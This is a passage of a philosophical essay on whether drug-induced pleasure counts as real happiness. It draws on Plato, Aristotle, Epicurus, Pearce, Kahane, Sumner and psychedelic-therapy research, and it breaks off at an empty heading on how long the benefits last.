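Mental activity sometimes seems to matter more than comfort. Hawkins repeats the philosopher James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who in his final illness preferred thinking in torment to taking painkillers that dulled his thoughts. If this choice was good for Freud, pleasure and pain aren't the only things in experience that matter. But Hawkins notes that the example doesn't show that anything outside experience matters, since thinking clearly is itself something we experience. The example is an objection to drugs that cloud the mind, but a harmless euphoric drug might not do that.

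### Accepting the conclusion

Some people accept that the machine or the pill would be good for us. Stock seemed surprised that anyone would refuse his pills, and a sizeable minority in most of the surveys would enter the machine. Nozick asks such readers to check whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds only because they already believed that nothing but experience could matter. If so, they have used their theory to decide the case that was supposed to test it. This objection doesn't apply to someone who felt drawn to the machine from the start.

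David Pearce, a British philosopher, wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering and then to make people far happier than anyone is today. In *Superhappiness*, published by BLTC, the organisation he founded, he answers ten objections to this plan. Most people return to roughly their usual level of happiness after good or bad events, and Pearce proposes to raise that level genetically. He starts by assuming that, of two otherwise similar pieces of music, friendships or worlds, the more enjoyable one is better. He thinks anyone who rejects this in a particular case should have to explain why.

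Pearce has little enthusiasm for today's mood-altering drugs. He dismisses alcohol as a poor way to improve well-being, and complains that antidepressants often don't work and can trigger mania, in which people lose their critical judgement. He wants people to feel wonderful while keeping their insight, empathy and social intelligence. Cocaine, with its brief high and comedown, fails that standard. He also criticises wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, as "effective but indiscriminate". If people feel equally good whatever happens, pleasure no longer guides their choices.

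Pearce uses humour to illustrate the point. Stimulating one area of the brain's left temporal lobe can make everything seem hilarious, so that a good joke seems no funnier than anything else. He would rather adjust people's sense of humour so that they laughed more at things they found funny. He proposes the same for happiness. Future people would live on "gradients of bliss", feeling better or worse as things went well or badly, but always far happier than we are. They would get their most intense pleasures from the activities they considered most worthwhile.

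Pearce argues that Nozick's example doesn't apply to this proposal, because the happier people Pearce envisions would not retreat into fantasy. He notes that the happiest people today tend to have the fullest social lives, while depressed people tend to withdraw. That is only a correlation, and having friends may be what makes people happy. But a higher mood doesn't require anyone to live in a tank. A scientist with Pearce's improved brain would make real discoveries and enjoy them more, so she would have both things Yudkowsky wanted.

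Pearce sometimes separates the two. He also imagines finding the brain activity behind the experience of beauty, strengthening it, and letting people switch it on at will, perhaps by thought alone. They could then be overwhelmed by beauty while looking at a blank wall, which would put them in much the same position as a chemist who took Stock's pill and went home early.

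## Does eudaimonia exclude drug-induced pleasure?

Ancient Greek philosophers asked what *eudaimonia*, or living well, consists in, and whether a person could have it just by feeling enough pleasure. Tiberius and Li (2023) explain in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* that the Greeks took eudaimonia to be the goal of human life by definition, so they argued only about its nature. Most of them would have denied that someone who spent his life on Martin's drug was living well, even if the drug did no harm. They had weaker grounds for denying that Martin's half-hour at the party did him any good.

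### Plato's jars and the man with an itch

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues with Callicles, who thinks the best life is one of having large desires and satisfying them. Socrates asks him to imagine two men with jars of wine, honey and milk, which are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he fills them and thinks no more about it. The other man's jars leak, and he must refill them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Callicles replies that the man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone, whereas a pleasant life needs as much as possible flowing in. Socrates answers that jars can keep taking in a lot only if they have large holes.

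The analogy of the leaky jars fits real cocaine, since someone who takes a third dose to recover the feeling of the first is refilling a jar that leaks faster each time. But it gives us no reason to object to the harmless drug, which Martin could take without missing it the next day.

Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch, who may scratch as much as he likes, can live happily by scratching all his life. This is closer to the harmless drug, because nothing limits the man's supply of pleasure and Socrates mentions no ill effects. Callicles says the scratcher would live pleasantly, and therefore happily. When Socrates moves on to a sexual example that he expects Callicles to find shameful, Callicles asks Socrates whether he isn't ashamed to bring it up.

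Socrates and Yudkowsky each ask whether a pleasure that nobody admires counts as happiness, but for opposite purposes. Yudkowsky wants to stop people from narrowing the word "happiness" when it has unwelcome implications, while Socrates wants Callicles to narrow it. Callicles is consistent about the itch. His later embarrassment shows that he finds some pleasures contemptible, but a contemptible life might still be good for the person living it. A hedonist who didn't mind being laughed at could give Callicles' answer and keep to it.

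### Can a pleasure be false?

Plato addresses the question of genuine happiness more directly in the *Philebus*, where Socrates claims that some pleasures are false. Protarchus, defending pleasure, objects that opinions can be false but pleasures can't. Socrates concedes that anyone who feels pleasure really feels it, just as anyone who holds an opinion really holds it. But he argues that the pleasure may rest on nothing real, as when a man enjoys picturing a heap of gold he will never own.

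A pleasure is "false" in this sense when it rests on a mistaken opinion, not when it is faked. If cocaine wrongly convinces Martin that his business will recover, his pleasure at the thought is false. His pleasure would not be false in this sense if he felt splendid without believing anything of the kind.

Socrates also says we misjudge the size of pleasures. They seem greater beside pains, just as things look larger or smaller than they are when we see them from too near or too far away. In an extreme case, people who have only stopped hurting think they are enjoying themselves. In *The Republic*, Plato compares them to someone who climbs from the bottom of a place to the middle and thinks he is going up to the top. Plato thinks most of the violent bodily pleasures are relief from pain, and that only the wise person's pleasure is entirely true and pure.

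This describes some drug use well. A woman who has felt wretched since yesterday's binge takes another dose and feels marvellous, and part of what she enjoys may be the end of the crash, as the opponent-process theory of addiction would suggest. But someone who is already in good spirits when he first tries cocaine starts from the middle and really does go up. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects to the idea that pleasure always relieves a painful lack. He says that people who hold it are thinking of hunger and food, and forget the pleasures of learning, smells, and many sights and sounds, which need not follow any pain. A first high seems to be another pleasure of this kind.

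Socrates also argues in the *Philebus* that the greatest pleasures come from a bad condition of soul or body. People with a fever enjoy drinking more than healthy people do, because they are thirstier, and dissolute people have more intense pleasures than self-restrained people. This is a good reason not to judge how well someone is living by their most intense pleasure. But it doesn't show that the pleasure is less intense than it seems, and a hedonist who adds up pleasures over time can agree that a feverish man is badly off on the whole.

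#### The life of an oyster

In Plato's dialogue, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would like to enjoy the greatest pleasures all his life, and whether he would then need anything else. Protarchus says that he would have everything. Socrates then removes memory, knowledge, true opinion and the power of calculation from that life. Without them, Protarchus could not remember past pleasures, foresee future ones, or even know that he was enjoying himself. Socrates compares this to the life of an oyster, and Protarchus admits that he could not choose it.

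A hedonist might reply that memory and anticipation are pleasant, so the oyster is missing some pleasure. But Socrates has already included the greatest pleasures in the example, and Protarchus still wants his mind. A better reply is that a pleasure may not be a pleasure at all if whoever has it cannot notice it, in which case Socrates has described something impossible. Either way, the example applies more to a brain rewired for nothing but pleasant sensation than to Martin, who can remember the party and look forward to the next one. Socrates doesn't recommend a life of thought without pleasure either. He agrees with Protarchus that everyone would prefer a life combining the two.

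### Aristotle on living well

Aristotle remarks that to call happiness the chief good "seems a platitude", and that we still need to know what it is. (His translator W. D. Ross uses "happiness" for *eudaimonia*.) His own answer depends on the idea that human beings have a function, as flute-players and eyes do:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. The human function can't be nutrition and growth, which we share with plants, or perception, which we share with horses and oxen. What remains is an active life guided by reason.
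3. To perform a function well is to perform it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue. Any lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good one plays it well.
4. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. If there are several virtues, it is activity in accordance with the best and most complete.

He adds that this must go on "in a complete life", because one swallow does not make a summer. On this definition, no half-hour can be eudaimonia, whether Martin spends it on cocaine or on philosophy. The question is whether the high could be *part* of living well.

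Step 2 is open to doubt because something peculiar to human beings, such as refining cocaine, need not be good for them. Many critics also object that the argument conflates being a good specimen of humanity with having a life that is good for oneself. A brave soldier who dies young may be an excellent man, but his excellence may have been bad for him. Aristotle partly allows for such cases, since he thinks eudaimonia also requires some health, money and good fortune.

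#### Where pleasure gets its worth

Aristotle thinks that the happy life is pleasant and that pleasure completes an activity. But he also thinks each activity has its own pleasure, which is good, bad or neutral depending on the activity. For example, the pleasure of proving a theorem is good because proving theorems is worth doing, and the pleasure of cheating someone is bad no matter how much the cheat enjoys it.

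Aristotle supports this by observing that people who enjoy geometry become better at it, because the pleasure proper to an activity sharpens and prolongs it. Pleasures from other sources, which he calls alien, damage an activity in much the same way as pain does. Someone who loves the flute can't follow an argument when he overhears a flute being played, and people in the theatre eat the most sweets when the actors are poor.

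Aristotle also offers two cases as evidence that pleasure is not all we want. He says nobody would choose to live with a child's mind throughout life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy, or to enjoy doing something utterly disgraceful, even if he never suffered for it. The second case resembles the harmless drug because no pain follows. Aristotle adds that we would want to see, remember and know things even if doing so brought no pleasure.

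The child's life is a better objection to Martin's drug than the disgraceful deed, since taking a harmless drug need not be disgraceful. Children are often happy in the psychological sense, and we are glad of it, but we would be appalled if a grown woman's mind returned permanently to the age of four, even if she laughed more than before. Our horror is only partly for the people who would have to look after her, since we would feel it even if she had plenty of willing nurses. Hedonists have to explain why this reaction shouldn't count against their view.

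Aristotle suggests three replies to someone who cites disgraceful pleasures as evidence that pleasure is bad. The first is that they aren't really pleasant, except to people in a bad condition. The second is that the pleasure is desirable but not from that source, as wealth is desirable but not as a reward for betrayal. The third is that pleasures from noble and base sources differ in kind. People who dismiss drug happiness as false often choose the first reply, but it is hard to believe of a high that healthy volunteers also enjoy. A critic of cocaine who chooses the second can accept that Martin's elation is good and object only to how he got it.

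### Does a high belong to any activity?

We can now set out an Aristotelian argument against the high:

1. A pleasure contributes to living well only if it belongs to a worthwhile activity.
2. A drug high belongs to no worthwhile activity.
3. So a drug high contributes nothing to living well.

The argument doesn't depend on harm, so it applies to the harmless drug as well as to cocaine. It also avoids the No True Scotsman charge, because Aristotle didn't invent its first premise to deal with drugs and would apply it to scratching or overeating too. But both premises need qualification.

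The second premise is most plausible when someone takes the drug and lies on a sofa. But this case is awkward for Aristotle's theory, since he says that pleasure doesn't arise without activity. He could reply that feeling one's own body is an activity of sorts, but then the pleasure is worth no more than the feeling of a rush. Martin, however, is at a party, enjoying a conversation with a dull guest. If the drug has made him interested in what the guest is saying, his pleasure may belong to the conversation and improve it. If he is enjoying the rush and would be just as pleased whatever the guest said, the pleasure is alien, like the flute, and he probably isn't listening.

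Suppose a translator takes the stimulant methylphenidate and becomes absorbed in a difficult poem. She enjoys weighing one word against another, so she keeps going until she gets the line right. By Aristotle's test, this pleasure is proper to translating, although she would not have felt it without the tablet. Her colleague takes the same drug and feels so pleased with his first draft that he doesn't check it. His pleasure is alien because it makes him translate worse. Both pleasures have the same chemical origin, so that origin can't be what disqualifies his.

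An Aristotelian might object that the first translator's concentration is not her own achievement, because virtue is a settled trait of character. But we don't usually deny credit to someone who reads well only with glasses or works well only after coffee. The objection would be stronger if she never learned to concentrate and could do nothing when the tablets ran out.

#### Rest and sunbathing

Idle pleasures are hard to square with the first premise, that pleasure counts only when it belongs to a worthwhile activity. Suppose a woman lies in the sun for an hour after lunch, thinking about nothing in particular. Either sunbathing is a worthwhile activity or her hour adds nothing to her life. Aristotle would say that she is resting, and that we rest in order to be active again. He quotes with approval Anacharsis's saying that we should amuse ourselves so that we can exert ourselves.

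This explains the value of a rest in the middle of a working week, but not of a rest with nothing after it. If the woman is ninety and dies in her sleep that night, her hour in the sun still seems to have been good. And if rest counts because it restores us, the harmless drug may count for the same reason, since it might send Martin home cheerful and ready to look for a job.

Aristotle also recognises neutral activities with neutral pleasures, so he could treat both the sunbathing and the high as permissible amusements, neither good nor bad. This seems right about how little they matter, though it is harsh on the old woman. But he can firmly exclude a life devoted to amusement, since he says it would be strange to take trouble and suffer hardship all one's life in order to amuse oneself. His case against the drug is therefore strong if it replaces most of a person's activities, but weak if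 the person uses it for half an hour on Fridays.

### Epicurus, the sober hedonist

Not every Greek philosopher thought eudaimonia required more than pleasure. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that pleasure is the goal of life. But he says in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that "sober reasoning", which frees us from troubling beliefs, makes life pleasant, and that continual drinking-bouts do not.

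Epicurus defines pleasure as the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul. Tiberius and Li explain that his school distinguished the pleasure of satisfying a recurring desire, such as eating when hungry, from the steady pleasure of being undisturbed. The Epicureans valued the steady kind. According to Epicurus, we need pleasure only when its absence pains us. Someone free from pain and fear has nothing left to look for, so a high could not make her life better, though Epicurus need not call it bad.

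Epicurus also says that every pleasure is good but not every pleasure is worth choosing, because some bring greater annoyances. He would refuse the cocaine because the comedown outweighs the half-hour of pleasure. The harmless drug has no comedown. He might still warn Martin against getting used to luxuries, since people enjoy them most when they need them least. But this is practical advice, and Martin could follow it by taking the drug only occasionally.

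A pill that brought lasting tranquillity would be a harder case for Epicurus than one that brought euphoria. He thinks we become calm by reasoning, for instance by seeing that death is nothing to us. If a pill removed the fear of death and left the person with no other troubles, it would produce the state he recommends. He could reply that the person's false beliefs would eventually disturb them again. If they never did, he would have to accept the pill or admit that he valued understanding for its own sake.

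Brandon Smith (2026), in *The Rich Complexity of Eudaimonism*, argues that Epicurus belongs to the same tradition as Aristotle because they agree about the form of eudaimonia. It depends partly on facts about human nature and partly on the person's own beliefs and feelings, it is stable, and people want it only for its own sake. On this reading, nobody can be "blindly happy", because a person who is living well knows what is good for her and is glad to have it. A drug high feels good, but it isn't stable. The happiness of the people with permanently rewired brains in the 2008 example would be stable enough. To deny that they had eudaimonia, a eudaimonist would have to show that they were mistaken about what human beings need, or that they no longer had any beliefs about it.

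### Should we translate it as "happiness"?

People sometimes cite Aristotle to show that drug users aren't really happy. Whether he supports them depends partly on whether *eudaimonia* should be translated as "happiness". Tiberius and Li describe a dispute over this between Julia Annas, a historian of ancient philosophy, and Daniel Haybron. Haybron prefers "flourishing" or "well-being" because "happiness" now refers mainly to a state of mind. Annas defends "happiness" because she thinks that ancient and modern people start from the same idea, a conventionally successful life that the person living it finds satisfactory, and that other translations hide this.

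Ordinary English uses "happiness" in both senses, so ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. If a woman has just left her husband and her mother asks "Are you really happy?", her mother is probably asking about more than her mood. "Well-being" is an imperfect substitute, since people associate it with utilitarianism and can also apply it to plants, which have no eudaimonia.

The mother uses "really" without claiming that her daughter's feelings are fake, and "genuine" in our question can reasonably be read the same way. In this sense, someone can hear about Martin's superb Friday night and still say that he isn't really happy. But Annas's translation gives no reason to deny that he was happy in the psychological sense.

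The philosopher Nicholas D. Smith (2008) used both senses when he answered a reader's question about a "happiness drug". He imagined an addict with a lifetime's supply of his drug and protection from all its usual harms. He said the addict would be happy in the subjective sense, perhaps supremely so. But because we recoil from such a life, he concluded that either happiness is not our ultimate goal or true happiness also has an objective part. These conclusions differ mostly in wording, and whichever we accept, we still have to say what the addict lacks.

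### Human nature and one's own nature

Modern eudaimonists usually say that he lacks fulfilment, meaning the development and use of capacities that belong to his nature. They disagree about whether "his nature" means human nature in general or his nature as an individual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first view with a couch potato who is contented and gets what he wants. An Aristotelian denies that he is doing well, because he leaves most of his human capacities unused. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot discussed a more disturbing case, a doctor's description of a patient who, after a lobotomy, was perfectly happy picking up leaves all day. Foot thought no loving parent would arrange the operation for a normal child. Her example is closer to the rewired brains than to Martin, who has all his capacities on Saturday morning.

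Haybron defends the second view in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), arguing that well-being consists at least partly in fulfilling one's individual nature, including one's emotional nature. A solitary mathematician who has never wanted close friends might then be doing very well, although her lack of friends would count as a deficiency under a theory based on general human capacities. On the individual view, we also can't call a life of highs bad just because most people would find it empty. We would have to ask whether it suited the person living it, and someone as sociable as Martin would probably find that it didn't.

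Both views have difficulty when the nature they use as a standard changes. If surgeons alter a woman's brain so that constant bliss suits her perfectly, her new nature may be completely fulfilled. To object, a defender of the individual view has to judge her by her old nature, and then explain why we shouldn't also judge a confident man by the shy boy he used to be. A defender of the general view can still appeal to human nature, but only while the woman remains enough like other people for it to be relevant.

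### What the questionnaires measure

Some psychologists have tried to measure eudaimonia with questionnaires. The best-known eudaimonic scales, by the psychologist Carol Ryff, ask people how far they agree with statements about their autonomy, mastery of their surroundings, personal growth, good relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Hedonic scales, by contrast, typically ask people how often they have pleasant and unpleasant feelings and how satisfied they are with their lives.

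People who score high on hedonic scales usually score high on eudaimonic ones too. *Reconsidering Happiness* (Kashdan, Biswas-Diener and King, 2008) argued that this overlap was too large to treat the scales as measuring two separate kinds of happiness. *Different Types of Well-Being?* (Disabato, Goodman and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 7,617 people from 109 countries. After allowing for measurement error, it estimated a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that the two scores rose and fell together perfectly. Goodman and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.98 between a hedonic measure and one covering positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because both measures include questions about pleasant feelings.

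The correlations don't show that making people feel good with a drug also makes them flourish. They come from comparing different people, most of whom feel good for ordinary reasons, such as having friends and work they like. A drug can change the feeling without changing the rest, just as high heels add to a person's height without lengthening their arms, even though height and arm span are closely correlated among adults.

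The scales also measure what people think of themselves. At eleven on Friday night, Martin might strongly agree that he is growing as a person and has excellent relations with others. His sister might disagree, and on Aristotle's account she could be right. So even if cocaine raised both scores equally, a eudaimonist could reply that the questionnaire measured Martin's confidence in his life rather than the quality of his activities. But the eudaimonist would then need another way to judge those activities.

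### Is "eudaimonia" just another word for "good"?

The Greeks defined eudaimonia as the goal of life, so an appeal to it looks like a clear example of what Yudkowsky suspected, that "happiness" has come to mean "good". A critic who says only that drug pleasure isn't eudaimonia is saying that it isn't the best sort of life, without giving a reason. To avoid this problem, the critic needs criteria for eudaimonia that we can apply before deciding whether a life is good.

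| Account of eudaimonia | Can we apply it without first judging what is good? | Does a lifelong harmless high qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of life, whatever that is | No | No answer |
| Epicurus: freedom from pain and trouble | Largely | Perhaps, if it brings lasting calm |
| Aristotle: excellent activity over a complete life | Partly | No |
| Fulfilment of human capacities | Partly | No, if most capacities go unused |
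| Fulfilment of one's own nature | Largely, if we can discover that nature | Depends on the person |

Aristotle's account is only partly independent of value judgements because it requires activity to be "excellent". We don't need to decide what is good to see whether someone reasons, makes things and looks after friends, but we do need to decide it to say which of these activities are worthy. For Aristotle, what is truly pleasant is whatever the good man enjoys. If we then identify the good man by his enjoying the right things, the definition is circular. Aristotle can avoid this by describing the good man's virtues separately, as he does at length for courage, justice and others, although those descriptions also contain value judgements.

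Theories that define flourishing as the development of human capacities have a similar gap. People have capacities for cruelty and for being delightfully drunk, but nobody lists these among the capacities a flourishing person must develop. If a theorist excludes them because they are bad, the definition of flourishing already relies on an idea of what is good. Excluding them because they interfere with many other capacities avoids this circularity, but it would not rule out a drug that interfered with nothing.

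These gaps matter less for extreme cases. A man who lies on a sofa in bliss for forty years is doing hardly anything, and an Aristotelian can say so without settling which activities are excellent or considering drugs at all. But the gaps matter a good deal for Martin's Friday evenings, when he is talking, laughing and being kind to a bore. To exclude that half-hour from eudaimonia, the critic would have to show that the drug makes his conversation or his friendships worse.

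## Are antidepressants and psychedelics different from cocaine?

Many people who would deny that cocaine made Martin happy would say that an antidepressant gave a friend her happiness back. Both feelings have a chemical cause, so if these people are consistent, they must be relying on some difference between the drugs.

Antidepressants and psychedelics differ from cocaine more clearly in how they affect people's lives than in how they act on the brain. The most widely prescribed antidepressants, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) such as Prozac, block the serotonin transporter, as cocaine does, but they take weeks to improve mood and don't produce a high. Psilocybin, the active ingredient in "magic" mushrooms, is a psychedelic, a drug that alters perception and the sense of self, in this case for several hours. The table describes typical cases, though users vary a good deal.

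| | Cocaine | An antidepressant that works | Psilocybin with psychological support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Rarely more than an hour | As long as the person takes it, and sometimes longer | Several hours, with benefits that may last for months |
| Does mood still respond to events? | Less than usual during the high | Usually, though some people feel numb | Usually, once the session is over |
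| Effect on beliefs | May inflate confidence | May correct unduly bleak beliefs | May bring insights or convictions, true or false |
| Dependence | Serious risk of compulsive use | Little craving, but stopping can cause withdrawal symptoms or relapse | Little sign of compulsive use |
| Does the person endorse the change when sober? | Often not, though some do | Often | Often |

### Does it ever matter that a drug was the cause?

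In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, imagined a young man at a party who has taken Ecstasy (MDMA). He tells a young woman that he loves her and wants to marry her, and he means it. The Council called his feelings fake because nothing about her has inspired them and he is not in his right mind.

The woman would be wise to turn him down, but the drug matters to her mainly as evidence. Love normally includes knowing someone and caring what happens to them, and she can infer from the Ecstasy that he does neither and will probably have changed his mind by Monday. She should have similar doubts about a man who proposed in the euphoria of surviving a plane crash. Elation doesn't involve this sort of knowledge or commitment, so the loss of Martin's elation by Saturday wouldn't show that he lacked it on Friday.

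The Council was less critical of SSRIs, which it thought could not implant a groundless emotion. It discussed Sally, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, who was timid and desperate until she took the SSRI Prozac in her forties. She then negotiated a promotion, began dating, and married. The Council thought Prozac made Sally happy only indirectly, by enabling her to do things that made her happy. But it feared that people might use such drugs to become "happy for no good reason at all", or to grieve less than a death deserved.

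### Whose happiness is it?

One complaint about drug-induced happiness is that it isn't authentic, meaning it doesn't belong to the person who feels it. The bioethicist Carl Elliott raised a related worry when he spoke to the Council. In *Happiness and Sadness*, Elliott (2002) borrowed an example from the novelist Walker Percy. Two men live in Short Hills, New Jersey, and both have rewarding jobs and good relationships. One feels good and at home in his life, while the other feels bad and out of place. A psychiatrist with a depression questionnaire would say the contented man is better off. Percy wasn't sure, because he thought some situations ought to make people feel alienated.

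Elliott concluded that we can't tell whether a feeling is appropriate only from how good it feels. If a man's life is spiritually empty, a drug might remove his discomfort and leave the emptiness. He accepted that SSRIs might instead help such a man to change his life, as Prozac seems to have helped Sally. He was worried specifically about happy consumers, and he didn't deny that the contented man was happy.

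Elsewhere Elliott expressed concern that drugs might alter characteristics fundamental to a person's identity. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, replies that this worry often confuses two meanings of "identity". Numerical identity is what makes someone the same being over time. Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself, including her values, her roles and the story she tells about her life. A drug that made a shy woman confident might change her narrative identity, but she would still be the same being and would remember having been shy. Losing her numerical identity would be a disaster, because she would cease to exist, but she might reasonably choose to revise her narrative identity, and people often go to psychotherapists to do so. DeGrazia had already argued in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that people can be true to themselves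 while changing themselves, because the self isn't just something we discover.

Some patients say that a drug made them more themselves. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* retells the story of Tess, another of Kramer's patients, who was abused as a child and later became depressed. She improved remarkably on Prozac, and about eight months after she stopped taking it, she told Kramer, "I'm not myself." Other patients say the opposite. In *I want to live life, not just be in it!*, a study of people who were reducing or stopping psychiatric medication, a woman called Hannah recalls feeling nothing for her children or her partner, although she knew that she loved them. People who are giving up a drug are more likely than others to have disliked it, and Hannah may not have been taking an antidepressant. Still, her experience and Tess's suggest that psychiatric drugs neither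 always hide a true self nor always reveal one.

Like Tess, Martin could say that he is his real self when he is confident at the party, and not when he stares at the wall on Wednesday. If people's own descriptions settled the matter, a cocaine high could be authentic too. Huang (2015) objects that DeGrazia pays too little attention to rationality and self-correction. On a stricter account that included these, Martin's claim would be weak if he made it every Friday and withdrew it every Saturday. DeGrazia himself makes an exception for extreme changes that cut people off from reality, but a half-hour high seldom does that.

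Even if the confident Martin isn't the real one, he may still be happy. A dour uncle who dances all night at a wedding is acting out of character, but nobody would take this as evidence that he wasn't enjoying himself.

### Joy about nothing

Another complaint is that drug-induced joy doesn't fit the facts. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object warrants it. Fear, for example, fits a charging bull but not a harmless spider. If joy fits only something good, then joy without anything good to warrant it is defective, much as a belief without evidence is.

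In *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, Kahane (2011) distinguishes hedonic reasons (reasons to make ourselves feel better) from affective reasons (reasons to have a particular feeling). We have hedonic reasons to take painkillers and to eat food we like. We can criticise people's emotions because there are affective reasons for them, but nobody can sensibly criticise a man for not enjoying his dinner. The two kinds of reason often conflict. If a holiday could prevent us from grieving for someone we loved, we would have a hedonic reason to go, but Kahane thinks few of us would think it right to go.

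Kahane describes two ways in which a drug might corrupt our emotions. It might make us feel good when we have reason to feel bad, as Martin does if he feels superb about a life that is falling apart. Or it might make us feel what we ought to feel, but not *because* we ought to feel it. He compares this to taking a pill that gives you a true belief for which you have no evidence. Ruth's elation at her daughter's wedding is partly like this. She has excellent reasons for joy, but the cocaine in her drink would have lifted her mood even if the groom had not turned up.

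Misplaced joy is still joy, so this argument can't show that Martin or Ruth wasn't happy in the psychological sense. It might show that Martin's joy is worth less to him than other joy, but only if having fitting emotions is itself good for a person. Kahane leaves that question open.

Kahane also concludes that the argument isn't a persuasive objection to drugs that improve mood. One reason is that our emotions already fit events rather badly. He cites evidence that, after good or bad events, most people return to a usual level of happiness that depends heavily on innate temperament, though he notes that people don't always adapt fully to severe disability. A gloomy woman whose life is going well isn't responding to the good things in it, and a drug might help her do so. Kahane also thinks we should direct our feelings more towards the good in the world than towards the bad, which would favour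 drugs that raise mood. This reason rests largely on his own intuition, and someone who thought suffering deserved equal attention could reject it.

Kahane mainly discusses drugs that people take regularly and that have a steady effect. He says his arguments extend fairly easily to drugs that cause short-lived ecstasy. But part of his defence is that drugs can correct a gloomy temperament. Half an hour of cocaine on a Friday can't do that, so this part of the defence gives Martin little support.

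#### Moods and the telephone test

The fittingness argument is harder to apply to moods. A woman who wakes up cheerful may not be cheerful *about* anything. If joy about nothing is defective, then so are her mood and most other good moods. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* notes that many researchers distinguish moods from emotions but disagree about how. Kahane treats a mood as a general orientation that shapes a person's more specific emotions.

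This suggests that we should assess a mood by the emotions it leads to. Suppose Martin gets a call at the party saying that his sister is in hospital. If he is upset, his good mood hasn't stopped him from responding to what matters to him. If he says "What a pity" and goes back to dancing, the drug has stopped him from responding to something he cares about. He might also respond *better* than usual to some things, for instance by noticing that the bore's stories are quite funny.

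Some medicines do no better than cocaine on this test. Hannah's medication seems to have failed it without giving her any euphoria. People can also fail it without taking a drug, as when someone newly in love barely notices a friend's bad news.

In *Human Dignity and the Manipulation of the Sense of Happiness*, Morioka (2012) imagines a drug that fills people with happiness for a couple of days, whatever happens to them. In his example, a parent sees a runaway car kill their child, an ambulance crew administers the drug, and the parent smiles and says how happy they are. Morioka thinks the parent has lost the "freedom to feel unhappiness", and with it a life of dignity. He then imagines a brain implant that its user could switch off at any time, but she feels so good that she never wants to. Morioka argues that she is formally but not substantively free to feel unhappy, and he compares her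 condition to addiction.

Morioka doesn't object to a drug that merely lifts someone out of despair. Even if she could never do without the drug, it would free her from being dominated by unhappiness and let her get on with her life. So he doesn't think dependence on a drug is enough to deprive someone of dignity.

Cocaine differs from both of Morioka's imaginary cases because the happiness it produces is over within the hour, so it can hardly trap Martin. If anything comes to dominate him, it will be craving. Morioka says that a life with dignity must also be free from domination by one's own desires, so his argument does apply to cocaine addiction. But it is then an objection to the drug's effect on desire, not to the happiness of an occasional user.

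### Sumner's condition

L. W. Sumner's account of well-being also concerns how a person's happiness relates to the rest of her life. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he takes happiness to be mainly satisfaction with one's life, and counts it as well-being only if it is both informed and autonomous. Happiness is informed if it doesn't depend on ignorance or error about facts that would change the person's own assessment of her life. It is autonomous if the standards by which she judges her life are really hers and didn't result from manipulation or oppression.

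Brink (2006) illustrates the first condition with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Kraut. A boy wants more than anything to be popular. His classmates, who despise him, elect him class president as a cruel joke, and he is euphoric. Brink notes that some people would deny that the boy is really happy. Sumner can say that the boy is happy, but that his happiness doesn't count as well-being because it would collapse if he knew the truth.

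Neither condition mentions drugs. Ruth would presumably still be satisfied with her life if she learned about her drink, so her satisfaction counts. Martin rates his life at nine out of ten during the party. That rating fails the first condition if he gives it only because he wrongly believes that his wife is coming back. If he sees his situation accurately, we still have to ask whether he is judging by his own standards. On Wednesday he rates the same life at four. If he then dismisses the nine as an effect of the cocaine, that is a reason to think the drug had temporarily replaced his standards. The citizens of *Brave New World* fail the second condition before they take any soma, because the state has conditioned them since infancy.

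Someone's approval of a drug that has changed her outlook is harder to interpret, since the drug may have produced the approval. Tess's remark is useful because she was off Prozac when she made it. But she was also slipping back into her old condition, and depression can distort judgement too.

### Do psychedelics comfort people with delusions?

Psychedelics make Sumner's first condition harder to meet because they can change what people believe about the universe. In several trials, people with terminal illnesses became less distressed after taking psilocybin, and some strongly felt afterwards that consciousness continues after death. The journalist Michael Pollan asked whether the treatment was "simply foisting a comforting delusion on the sick and dying".

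Letheby (2021), in *Naturalistic Entheogenics*, turns Pollan's question into an argument, which we can paraphrase as follows:

1. The mind is physical, and there are no gods, souls or cosmic consciousness.
2. If psychedelic therapy is bad for people's grasp of the truth, we should hesitate to recommend it.
3. If the first premise is true, psychedelic therapy *is* bad for people's grasp of the truth.
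4. So we should hesitate to recommend it.

Letheby finds the first two premises plausible but rejects the third. He accepts that the patients who benefit most tend to be those who have a "mystical-type" experience, which questionnaires define by features such as a sense of unity and sacredness. But people can score highly on these questionnaires without coming to believe in anything supernatural, as Pollan did after taking psilocybin. Some patients also improve without any such beliefs. In one online survey, a measure of psychological insight predicted reductions in depression and anxiety better than a measure of mystical experience did. More than 95 percent of participants reported at least one such insight, saying they had discovered how aspects of their lives affected their well-being. Letheby concludes that psychedelics work mainly by loosening people's fixed ideas of themselves, which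 allows them to see their lives differently.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the therapy *always* works by delusion, but it doesn't rule out that it works this way for some patients. If a dying woman comes to believe that her mind will survive her death, that belief may be what comforts her, even if other patients improve without it.

Insights about oneself can be mistaken too. In *Introduction to Philosophy of Psychedelics*, Letheby (2021) accepts that some may be "placebo insights", false insights that still help people, and recommends that patients scrutinise them soberly after the session. *Belief Now, True Belief Later* adds that beliefs about oneself, unlike the belief that the universe is conscious, can become true because one holds them. For example, a father who becomes convinced that he can be patient with his son may become more patient as a result.

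#### How long the benefits last

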